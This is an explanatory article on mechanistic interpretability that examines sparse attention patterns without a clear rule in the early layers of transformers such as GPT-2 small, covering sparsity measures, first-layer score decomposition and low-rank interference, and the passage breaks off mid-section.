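# Sparse attention without a clear rule in the early layers of transformers

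## What attention patterns are and what counts as a rule

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and at each position computes a prediction of the next token. Attention layers move information from one position to another. For every token, an attention layer computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and people who want to know how a model arrived at an answer often look at those weights first. Sometimes the weights are easy to describe, as when nearly all the weight is on the previous token. In other cases, some of them in the first layers, most of the weight is on two or three earlier tokens, and nobody can state briefly which tokens those will be.

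That is a nuisance for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network, because any account of a model that runs through such a layer includes a step nobody can spell out. Whether the step can be described and whether it matters to the model's output are separate questions, and we need some vocabulary to distinguish them.

### How one attention head works

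Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed transformers with at most two layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel with separate parameters and each add their own output to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total.

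Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query at the current position $i$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ give an attention score, with $d$ the number of components in a query. The softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

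$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies by an output matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. Each row belongs to one current token and sums to one.

For the text "The dog barked loudly", a head with $d = 4$ might have the query (2, 0, 2, 0) at the last token and the keys (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0) for the four tokens. The dot products are 2, 6, 0 and 2, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 1, 3, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09, 1.00 and 2.72, which add up to 26.52. Dividing each by this total gives the last token's row of attention weights, which is 0.10 for "The", 0.76 for "dog", 0.04 for "barked" and 0.10 for "loudly" itself.

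Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave the row unchanged. A score 2 higher than another gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much weight, so ordinary scores can produce uneven rows.

Now suppose the first components of the four values are 0, 4, 10 and 2. Their weighted sum is 0.10 × 0 + 0.76 × 4 + 0.04 × 10 + 0.10 × 2, or about 3.6. "The" and "loudly" have equal weights, but "The" adds nothing to this sum because its first component is 0.

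The formula doesn't depend on word order, apart from the ban on looking ahead, so models have to add information about position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's starting vector. Many newer models, including the Llama family, instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as their content.

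### Where a head attends and what it moves

The formula splits into two halves. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the scores, and only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Elhage and colleagues call this half the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The other half, the OV circuit, is the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head moves once it attends. To show that the split is real, they suggest a thought experiment in which an attention-only model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. On the second run the output is a linear function of the tokens, so only the OV circuit is left to understand.

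Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restated the two circuits in terms of features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for some property of the input. The OV circuit of a copying head turns "this token is X" into "say X". An induction head, which continues repeated sequences (after "A B … A" it promotes B), has the same sort of OV circuit. It differs in its QK circuit, which gives a high score to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token. Someone may also be able to describe what a head moves without being able to describe where it attends.

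### The familiar patterns

Many heads have attention patterns that look simple when drawn as a grid, with a row for each current token and a column for each token it can attend to. The table shows the fourth row of five idealised patterns.

| Pattern | Weights on tokens 1 to 4 | Picture in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Same token (the current one) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | the main diagonal |
| Previous token | 0, 0, 1, 0 | a line just below the diagonal |
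| Fixed offset (here two back) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | a parallel line further down |
| First token | 1, 0, 0, 0 | a vertical stripe at the left edge |
| Even spread | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | a shaded triangle, paler towards the bottom |

Real heads come close to these patterns. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) identifies a previous-token head in the first layer only from the line below the diagonal, and *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) describes both striped heads and heads with nearly even weights. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) replaces seven of every eight encoder heads with hand-written, fixed positional patterns and trains only the eighth.

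One formula covers all five. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, give every position $j$ a preference $\alpha(j)$ and every distance a preference $\rho(i-j)$, and set

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j))}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\alpha(m) + \rho(i-m))}$$

A high $\rho$ at distance 1 gives the previous-token pattern, a high $\alpha$ at position 1 gives the first-token pattern, and two flat lists give the even spread. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the two lists contain 8,192 numbers, while the full pattern has about 8.4 million entries, so the lists count as a short rule.

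Other rules depend on what the tokens are. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) screens heads for the induction pattern and for attention to an earlier copy of the current token, as well as for the positional classes. Some heads link verbs to their subjects or pronouns to the nouns they stand for. The list of patterns is still incomplete. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports square blocks that vanish when the model's input is random noise, and concludes that the field needs a finer taxonomy.

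### What "unstructured" means

A trained head always gives the same attention weights for the same text, so a pattern without a rule is one that people failed to predict, not a random one.

Large attention entries are unstructured, relative to a class of rules, if the best short rule in that class doesn't predict where they fall. The class could be, for example, everything the formula with $\alpha$ and $\rho$ can express, plus attention to repeated tokens. We test each rule on text that wasn't used to choose it, and count how many of the large entries it finds and how many of its predictions are wrong.

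Identifying a rule takes many rows. In the row for "loudly", most of the weight is on "dog", which is two tokens back. "Dog" is also the second token of the text, the only noun, and the only animal. All four rules fit this row equally well, and only other texts can distinguish them.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used an early version of the leftover class in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, a study of an older transformer that attends in both directions. They labelled about 400 patterns by hand as vertical, diagonal, a mix of the two, block-shaped, or "heterogeneous", meaning everything else, and then trained an image classifier to label the rest. Their upper estimate for the heterogeneous share ranged from 32% to 61%, depending on the task they had tuned the model for. They guessed that the linguistically interesting heads would be in this class, so the label at first marked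 patterns to study further.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, searched a much larger class of rules. For each head in four models they gave a language model a summary of the head's weights on simple children's stories and asked for a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. The language model got one chance to revise its program after seeing where it did best and worst. They scored a predicted pattern $\hat{A}$ by its overlap with the real one:

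$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

On the row for "loudly", the rule "attend two tokens back" scores 0.76/1.24, or 0.61. The previous-token rule scores 0.02.

For GPT-2 small, the program written for a given head scored 0.46 on average. When Hayes and colleagues let each head use the best program from the whole library, including those written for other heads, the average rose to 0.61. For TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, it rose from 0.28 to 0.67. (These figures are from their appendix; their main text gives 69% and 74% for the best programs.) The share of attention that counts as explained grew because more rules were allowed, while the heads stayed the same. Some of that gain is automatic, since the best of many programs can't score below any one of them. The search cost only about $150 in total, so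 a longer search might find programs that fit the heads this one missed.

If a rule can be any length, some rule will account for all of a head's attention pattern. A big enough lookup table can predict any pattern, and a head's own parameters, together with the layers below it, are already a perfect rule for it. So length has to count against a rule, but there is no agreed way to weigh length against fit.

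In GPT-2, Hayes and colleagues found the earlier layers generally harder to fit than the later ones. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found the early layers easiest to fit in the same model. They used lists of skip-gram rules ("token A came earlier and the current token is B"), and around 100 rules per feature described most features well. The two results don't contradict each other, because Hayes and colleagues predicted a head's attention weights, while Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues predicted features of its output. The claim that "the first layer is unstructured" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which rules failed and what they were meant to predict.

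How a head is classified also depends on the threshold. Xu assigns a head to a class when its attention to the target position is more than 30 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly. On Xu's 256-token test sequences, a head with just 12% of its attention on the previous token would count as a previous-token head under the printed formula. (The formula can't be exactly what Xu computed, because its ratio can't exceed the length of the text and Xu reports values above a million.) By Xu's test, no model in the panel has a first-token head in its first two layers. Hayes and colleagues, who classify each head by the program that fits it best, find that first-token programs dominate the early layers of GPT-2. The results may differ partly because the models are not identical, and partly because the best-fitting program can still fit poorly.

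A pattern may look random under one class of rules and still serve a sensible purpose. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, call a pattern unpredictable when the positions with high attention change erratically from one row to the next. Their main example is the retrieval head, which picks relevant information out of a long text. Rules about position fail to predict where such a head attends. A rule about meaning, such as "attend to the sentence that answers the question", might do far better, though it would be hard to write as a short program.

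### Sparse, rule-governed, needed

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections claimed to carry out a given behaviour. The standard example is a pair of heads in successive layers that together continue repeated sequences. The word has a different meaning in the names "QK circuit" and "OV circuit".

An ablation removes the output of one part of a model, or replaces it with a fixed or unrelated output, to see how the model's predictions change. Xu compares zeroing the heads of a supposed circuit with zeroing the same number of random heads from the same layers. If zeroing the supposed circuit does no more harm, the claim that those heads form the circuit is doubtful.

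We can ask whether an attention pattern is sparse, whether it follows a rule, and whether the model's output depends on it. A pattern is sparse if its rows put most of their weight on few tokens, and there are several ways to measure this.

People tend to infer one of these from another, with little support from the evidence. A head that spreads its attention evenly follows about the simplest possible rule, but it is not sparse. Hayes and colleagues found that replacing TinyLlama's best-fitted heads with programs, up to about a quarter of all heads, hurt performance at least as much as deleting them, so some of the most regular heads were close to dispensable. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes regular patterns that predict how a model will behave even when they do not implement the behaviour. Irregularity is no better a guide to a head's importance. For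 BERT, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.015 between whether a head has a heterogeneous pattern and whether it is a "super-survivor" of pruning (the removal of parts that a model can do without).

Answering the third question also requires distinguishing the head from its pattern. Halfway through training a small language model, Li and colleagues took the quarter of heads whose patterns varied least between texts and permanently fixed those patterns. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ended up 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention. Removing the same heads harmed performance more for the same amount of training text. The model could predict text nearly as well without computing new attention weights in these heads for every input, but it still used the information the heads moved.

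A head can be essential to a model even when it doesn't matter which tokens the head attends to. Suppose a small model's only job is to tell French from Finnish, and the two languages share no tokens. One head in its first layer gives every French token the value 1 and every Finnish token the value −1, and nothing else in the model carries this information. In each row, the head puts 90% of its weight on two earlier tokens, and no rule anyone has tried predicts which two, so the pattern is sparse and, so far, unstructured. But each row sums to one, so on a French text the head's weighted sum is exactly 1 whichever tokens it picks. Replacing the pattern with an even spread would leave the output exactly the same, while zeroing the head would leave the model guessing.

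## How sparse early attention is, and why sparsity alone shows little

The head that distinguished French from Finnish put 90% of its attention weight on two tokens, so its pattern was clearly sparse. Most rows are less clear-cut, and the usual measures of sparsity can give very different results for the same row.

### Measures of sparsity

The most common measure is the entropy of a row:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

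Entropy is 0 when a single token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. Its exponential, $e^{H_i}$, is the effective number of tokens, which equals 5 for a row split equally between five tokens. The participation ratio, $1/\sum_j A_{ij}^2$, also gives 5 for that row but is less sensitive to small weights.

We can also measure sparsity directly from the entries by adding up the weight of the $k$ largest, counting those above a threshold, or counting how many of the largest it takes to reach a fixed share of the weight. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) sets that share at 50%, and *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) sets it at 75%.

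Take a row over 101 tokens in which one token has half the weight and the other 100 have 0.005 each.

| Measure | Result for this row |
|---|---|
| Weight of the largest entry | 0.50 |
| Entries above 0.01 | 1 |
| Largest entries needed for 50% of the weight | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 |
| Effective number of tokens | 20 |
| Largest entries needed for 75% of the weight | 51 |

This row is very sparse if the half of its weight that is spread thinly doesn't matter, and fairly broad otherwise. That half could easily matter, because a hundred weak contributions that all point the same way add up to as much as the strong one.

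An effective number of 10 tokens means little without the length of the row. It is close to an even spread for the 12th token of a text but very sparse for the 4,000th. Averages over heads can be even more misleading. If half of a layer's heads each attend to one token and the other half spread their attention evenly over 256, the average entropy corresponds to 16 effective tokens, although no head's own effective number is near 16.

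None of these measures depends on which tokens get the weight. Moving the large weight in each row of a previous-token head to a randomly chosen earlier token removes the rule but leaves every number in the table's left-hand column unchanged for every row.

### Sparse rows from random scores

Softmax turns almost any scores that vary enough into sparse attention rows, so a head needs no special mechanism to produce sparse rows that follow no rule.

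Suppose the $n$ scores in a row are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiply them all by a number $\beta$ and raise it slowly from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 0$ all scores are equal, so the row is even and its entropy is $\ln n$. From there the entropy falls at a rate that *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) derives for any softmax:

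$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\, \text{Var}_A(\text{score})$$

The variance here is the variance of the original scores, with each token counted in proportion to its current attention weight. For normally distributed scores in a long row, this weighting shifts the bell curve upwards without changing its width, so the variance stays at $\sigma^2$. Adding up the fall from 0 to 1 gives

$$H \approx \ln n - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad e^{H} \approx n\, e^{-\sigma^2/2}$$

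With 256 tokens and $\sigma = 2$, the effective number is about 35, or 14% of the row. The highest score is typically about 5.7 above the mean, which gives that token roughly 300 times the weight of the median token. The ten highest-scoring tokens usually hold more than half of the weight. No rule could predict which ten, because we drew the scores at random.

Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva (2023), in *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration*, reached an equivalent result by assuming that queries and keys are Gaussian with a mean near zero. They showed that the logarithms of the attention weights are then roughly normal, with mean $-\ln n - \sigma^2/2$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The entropy of such weights is again $\ln n - \sigma^2/2$.

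*Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) makes the argument more informally, by comparing the largest of many random scores with a typical one. It adds that dot products vary more in high dimensions, which makes concentration more likely. But the attention formula divides dot products by $\sqrt{d}$ to cancel that growth. If queries and keys have independent components with variance 1, $\sigma$ is 1 in any dimension and the effective number is 61% of the row, which is not sparse.

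So training has to spread the scores out before attention can be sparse. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) fits this, as it finds concentrated attention in trained models but not in randomly initialised ones. A sparse row is therefore some evidence that a head has learned to give tokens different scores, but not that the differences follow a short rule.

The formula assumes a long row and a moderate $\sigma$. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) treats a softmax over independent Gaussian scores as a random energy model, a simple model from the physics of disordered magnets. In that model the weights "freeze" when $\sigma$ reaches $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Beyond this point, a few top tokens hold most of the weight however long the row is. The threshold is 3.3 for 256 tokens and 4.1 for 4,096. At the threshold our formula gives exactly one effective token, and above it the formula gives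 less than one, which is impossible.

Short rows deviate well before that. For 256 tokens and $\sigma = 2$, the effective number averages about 45, because so few draws seldom include the extreme scores that the formula depends on. The participation ratio deviates more, with its long-row formula, $n\,e^{-\sigma^2}$, giving about 5 where actual rows of this length average about 20.

The scores of a trained head are also not independent, since similar tokens tend to get similar scores and position affects them all. The formula is best used as a baseline. Even a perfect match with it wouldn't show that a head's scores are random, because entropy depends only on the scores in the row, not on which tokens have them.

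### What surveys find, layer by layer

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a survey, states that early layers tend to have lower entropy than later ones. Most measurements in language models contradict this, at least for the first layer.

The 2021 study counted the tokens needed to make up half the attention weight in two models with 12 heads per layer. In the first layer of each, seven heads needed more than ten tokens on average. The number fell in deeper layers and rose again in the last two. Nahshan and colleagues tracked attention entropy while training a small RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) with one head per layer. Entropy stayed high in the first layers and dropped to almost zero in the middle layers.

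Newer models show the same pattern in their early layers. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) plots entropy by layer for three open models on 11 tasks and finds that it falls sharply across the shallow layers in all of them. Entropy then rises and falls in the middle layers, and again near the end.

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports layer entropies for a small LLaMA model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. Layer 1 has the highest entropy, at 2.787. Layers 2 and 3 are in the lowest group, which ranges from 1.015 to 1.378. If these are natural logarithms, layer 1 has about 16 effective tokens and the lowest group has 3 or 4. An average over the early layers would hide this difference. The figure of 16 may also be an average over very different heads, since layer 1 scores very high on the paper's index of differences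 between heads.

Broad attention in the first layers matters when speeding up models by computing only part of the attention. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* reports that 1% of the attention entries is generally enough for 95% of normal performance on three benchmarks, but this figure is for whole models. Lee, Delacour and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference*, found that Llama-3.1-8B is extremely sensitive to a crude approximation of its first layer. They connect this with earlier findings of high entropy in shallow layers and with earlier methods that compute those layers exactly. The connection is plausible, but the entropy measurements come from other work.

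*MultiMax* (2024) replaces the softmax with a more flexible function, so that training can make each layer's attention sparser or smoother. In an image model trained this way, most layers ended up sparser than with an ordinary softmax, but the first two ended up less sparse.

One exception is *Value Residual Learning*, which finds that attention in Llama 8B and Mistral 7B is concentrated in the first layers, dispersed in the middle and concentrated again at the end. It measures the entropy of token importance, meaning how much attention each token receives over the whole sequence, so the result describes the columns of the attention pattern, not its rows. The two can differ completely. In a perfect previous-token head, every row has an effective number of 1, yet almost every token receives the same amount of attention. An attention sink, by contrast, makes both rows and columns look concentrated.

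Individual heads can be sparse even in a layer whose attention is broad overall. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in three open models that attend a fixed distance back. In Qwen2.5-7B, one such head in layer 0 and another in layer 2 concentrate on tokens more than 500 places back, so anyone who tested only short distances would class them as unstructured. Fixed-distance patterns persist on random prompts. For shorter distances, they traced the pattern to queries and keys that are nearly identical for all tokens before the model rotates them by position. The tokens themselves then hardly affect the scores, and several rotation speeds reinforce one another at one particular distance.

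The early layers of language models are not consistently sparse. Measured by row entropy, the first layer often has some of the broadest attention in the model, the next few layers can have some of the narrowest, and individual heads vary widely within a layer.

### Near and far in the first layers

GPT-2 small's first layer shows where some of this breadth comes from. Each token's key is roughly the sum of a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on its position (the split is inexact because the model rescales the vectors first). A softmax over the position part alone gives the head's positional kernel, which is the attention row the head would produce if every token in the text were identical.

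The kernels of the 12 heads barely change from one query to another, and they fall into three groups. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have local kernels, with most of the weight on the last few tokens. Heads 5 and 11 spread their weight almost evenly over the whole text. In the other seven, the weight falls slowly with distance. The second layer has more broad kernels, and local ones are common in the third and fourth.

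Heads with broad kernels can still produce sparse rows. Head 5 attends to earlier copies of the current token, and its flat kernel lets it do so at any distance. A single earlier copy in a long text can therefore get a large weight. Heads 1 and 10 also attend to copies but favour nearby ones. Several of the slowly fading heads depend only weakly on content and work more like a running average of the preceding text. Some neurons that read from them respond to a topic, such as cooking, or to British rather than American English.

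Another way to test whether early layers work locally is to cut a long prompt down to its last few tokens and compare the final token's residual stream with the one from the full prompt. When prompts from the Pile, a large public text dataset, are cut to five tokens, the two residual streams are much more similar in the early layers than in later ones. The similarity declines gradually over about the first ten layers and then levels off.

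This could be because each layer changes the stream only a little, so differences take time to build up. But keeping five tokens gives a much closer match than keeping only the current one, already after layer 0, so the early layers do make particular use of nearby tokens. Even with ten tokens kept, the match usually isn't perfect, so some information also arrives from further back. Punctuation and common words differ most from their full-prompt versions, and fragments of words differ least, perhaps because a model has to join the pieces of a word before it can do much else with them.

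The evidence for specialisation is modest. The curves for five and ten tokens fall almost in parallel, and much of the drop is in the early layers, which we'd also expect if long-range information entered there. The test also doesn't measure sparsity, because a head could spread its attention over the whole text and still have little effect on the residual stream.

### Patterns the surveys could not name

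*Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019) examined the attention patterns in a 128-layer model that generates small images pixel by pixel. Many early layers attended to neighbouring pixels, much as a convolutional network does. Layers 19 and 20 split attention by direction, one along the row and the other along the column.

Typical layers from 64 to 128 were highly sparse, and positions in them received attention rarely and only for specific images. Child and colleagues called this sparsity "data-dependent", a term that doesn't specify how the pattern changes with the input. Their faster model used fixed patterns, which they acknowledged couldn't reproduce everything the original had learned. In the original model, the sparse patterns with no stated rule were in the second half, and the early layers were easy to describe.

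*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, the source of the square blocks mentioned earlier, used a trained network instead of inspecting patterns by eye. The network's input was 72 million attention patterns, each covering 256 tokens of Java, from three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. It learned to fill in one half of a pattern from the other half. A clustering program then grouped each head's patterns by the network's internal summaries of them.

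Some clusters matched familiar shapes, such as diagonals and vertical stripes. The study found no match for the squares in earlier work. They occur at different sizes in different heads, and the method put large and small ones in separate clusters instead of grouping them as one motif. In the 3-billion-parameter model, most heads produced only a few clusters. Heads in the 7-billion-parameter model were much more varied, particularly in the later layers.

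If a network can fill in the missing half of an attention pattern, the pattern has some regularity. That regularity is weaker than a rule that predicts attention from the text, which the network isn't given. The network also works with the logarithms of the attention weights, which make faint structure easier to see, so a clear square in one of its pictures may contain only a small share of a head's attention. The study gives no evidence that the squares are specific to the first layers.

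## First-layer attention as a table of token pairs and positions

In the first layer of a transformer, we can work out which tokens a head favours without running the model. A deeper layer reads a residual stream that already contains material from other positions, so its score for two tokens can depend on everything before them. In GPT-2, the first layer's input at each position is only a vector for the token plus a vector for the position. Its score for a pair therefore depends only on which two tokens they are and where they stand. The model's weights fix every score the layer could ever produce, and we can write those scores down as a table. (In models that rotate queries and keys, the table needs an entry for each pair of tokens at each distance.)

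### The six terms of a first-layer score

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) worked this out for GPT-2 small in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. The main obstacle was LayerNorm, which GPT-2 applies to each vector before an attention layer. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean from every component, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each component by a trained factor and adds a trained constant. The division is the only difficult step, because the others are linear apart from the added constants. Kamoda and colleagues merged those other steps into the query and key matrices and the biases, which are constants that GPT-2 adds to every query and key.

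The key bias then doesn't affect the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row.

Write $t_i$ for the token vector and $p_i$ for the position vector at position $i$. Let $M$ be the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ after the merging, and $b$ the query bias multiplied by the key matrix. Before the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is

$$\frac{(t_i + p_i)^\top M\,(t_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top (t_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j}$$

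Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms.

| Term | Numerator | Behaviour in GPT-2's first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | $t_i^\top M t_j$ | high for particular pairs of tokens |
| Position–position | $p_i^\top M p_j$ | a wave, high near the current token |
| Position–token | $p_i^\top M t_j$ | little effect |
| Token–position | $t_i^\top M p_j$ | little effect |
| Token alone | $b^\top t_j$ | higher for rare tokens in several heads |
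| Position alone | $b^\top p_j$ | rises steadily through the text |

To measure how much each term matters, Kamoda and colleagues subtracted it from the scores, recomputed the softmax and checked how much the attention weights changed. Removing either of the two mixed terms changed the weights little, while removing any of the other four changed them more. The token-alone term raises the scores of certain tokens, whatever the current token is. In head 7 its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68, so it tends to give rare tokens higher scores.

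The two terms with $b$ exist only because GPT-2 has a query bias. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no query bias, so this part of the analysis doesn't apply to them.

The division by $\sigma$ complicates the table slightly, because $\sigma$ depends on both the token and the position. The effect is small for most positions, since nearly all of GPT-2's position vectors have the same variance, but the vector for the first position has a far higher variance. Dividing by a large $\sigma$ moves a negative score towards zero, which can give the first token a higher score than the other tokens.

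### Joining "Liber" and "tarian"

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, many of which are fragments of words. "Libertarian" can enter the model as "Liber" and "tarian", neither of which means much alone. Many researchers think that early layers join such fragments into a representation of the whole word, a step they call detokenization. Earlier work found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" as a unit. To help join the fragments, an attention head has to attend from "tarian" to "Liber".

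Kamoda and colleagues fixed "tarian" as the current token and used only the weights, with no prompt, to compute the token–token term for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come earlier. In head 4, "Liber" had the highest value, and " Liber" with a leading space had the second highest.

Head 7 has many similar entries. For "iens" the top two tokens are " sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "chloride" the top eight include "aluminum", "copper", "vinyl" and "sodium", and for "Jackson" the top tokens include "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse". The joining therefore also covers names and phrases made of whole words.

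Kamoda and colleagues chose these examples because they fit the hypothesis, so they also tested every token in the vocabulary. For each current token, they ranked all possible earlier tokens by the token–token term and compared the ranking with how often each one directly preceded the current token in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They summarised the match as an AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a token that directly preceded the current one scores higher than a token picked at random from the vocabulary. An AUROC of 0.5 means no relation.

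| Head | AUROC | Head | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 | 0.29 |

Heads 1 and 5, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, score below 0.5, which makes sense because words seldom directly follow themselves. Head 4 ranks "Liber" first for "tarian" but scores only 0.69, so a head can rank the right token first in one case and still be only moderately good on average.

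A high AUROC is limited evidence of word-joining. A head can score well by favouring any common predecessor, such as "of" before "the", though most of these pairs don't need joining. AUROC also ignores position. Head 11 has the second-highest AUROC, but its positional preferences are almost flat, so it may attend to a likely predecessor hundreds of tokens back.

In other heads, the position terms supply the missing preference for nearby tokens. The position-alone term rises almost in a straight line from the start of the text to the end. Since a head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones, this term always favors tokens close to the current one. The position–position term adds a wave that is also high nearby. After the softmax, the wave is barely visible, and the position terms by themselves would put most of the weight on the last few tokens.

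Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with attention on real text at position 500. Head 7 largely matched it. Head 1 attended mostly to the current token, because its token–token term is much larger than its position terms. In a random sample of tokens, the token–token term ranged from −47 to 127 in head 1 and from −35 to 31 in head 7. Scores are divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ before the softmax, so even the smaller range corresponds to a factor of about 3,800 in attention weight, which is ample for a sparse row.

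Kamoda and colleagues point out a gap in this account. Words that are a single token don't need joining, so a head that joins fragments should attend to close neighbours only selectively, but they haven't found the mechanism that controls this. They also studied only the attention scores of one layer. The scores make it likely that "tarian" receives information from "Liber", but what the model does with that information depends on the values and on later layers.

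### Billions of entries from 64 dimensions

The token–token table of a single head has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, or about 2.5 billion. GPT-2's first layer has 12 such tables. The position–position table is much smaller, with about a million entries.

GPT-2 computes each entry in the table, rather than storing it, as the dot product of a query and a key with 64 components each. The table's rank is therefore at most 64. (The rank is the number of independent rows needed to produce all the others as weighted sums.) More generally, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) notes, a head's query–key matrix is as wide as the residual stream, but its construction caps its rank. The queries and keys for the whole vocabulary contain 6.4 million numbers, which determine all 2.5 billion entries.

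Such a table can't hold arbitrary preferences. Suppose a head's ideal table gave every token exactly one partner, as "Liber" is the partner of "tarian", with a 1 for each pair of partners and a 0 everywhere else. This table has rank 50,257. To approximate it with rank 64, we could give each token a random unit vector as its query and use the same vector as its partner's key. Every intended entry is then exactly 1. The others should be 0, but random vectors in 64 dimensions overlap a little, so these entries scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.125. Each row has 50,256 of them, and the largest is usually about 0.5.

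A cleverer choice of directions could trim the extremes but not the typical size. For any table $T$ with $n$ rows and rank at most 64, where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of token $i$,

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{64}\Big(\sum_i T_{i\,\pi(i)}\Big)^2 = \frac{n^2}{64}$$

The intended entries contribute only $n$ to this total. The roughly $n^2$ unintended entries contribute the rest, so their squares must average about 1/64. Their typical size is the square root of that, which is again 0.125.

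Suppose the head multiplies the whole table by 20, so that a partner reliably gets most of the attention. This also raises the standard deviation of the unintended entries to 2.5. When the current token's partner isn't in the text, the row consists only of unintended entries, and we saw earlier that random scores with a standard deviation of 2 already give sparse rows. The head would then put most of its weight on a few tokens only because their directions happen to overlap with the query.

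Real tables are less extreme. Similar tokens can share partners, which takes fewer dimensions, and training can limit the worst overlaps to tokens that never occur in the same text, where they do no harm. A trained head can also learn to attend to some harmless token when no partner is present. But the head still has to fit its table into 64 dimensions, so some large entries may have no purpose.

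### Entries that serve no purpose

A second kind of compression affects what a head does after it has attended. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer models in terms of three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and the predicted next one. A full table of such triples would have more than 100 trillion entries. A head replaces it with two smaller tables, one for where to attend and one for what to predict:

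$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

Here $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current token and $c$ the next one. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Neither table can link "in" to "mind" or "at" to "bay", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

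Elhage and colleagues found such errors often in their models. They thought the arrangement was probably a good tradeoff overall, but also in some sense a bug. Anyone who lists the head's rules from its weights will find the two wrong phrases next to the two right ones, and can tell them apart only by knowing English.

When a model packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, the weights that connect those features have to overlap too, so some connections exist only as side effects of others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and regard them as essentially noise that doesn't help the model and may harm it.

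Their simplest model has 100 input features, each active 2% of the time, and must reproduce them after squeezing them through 20 dimensions:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$
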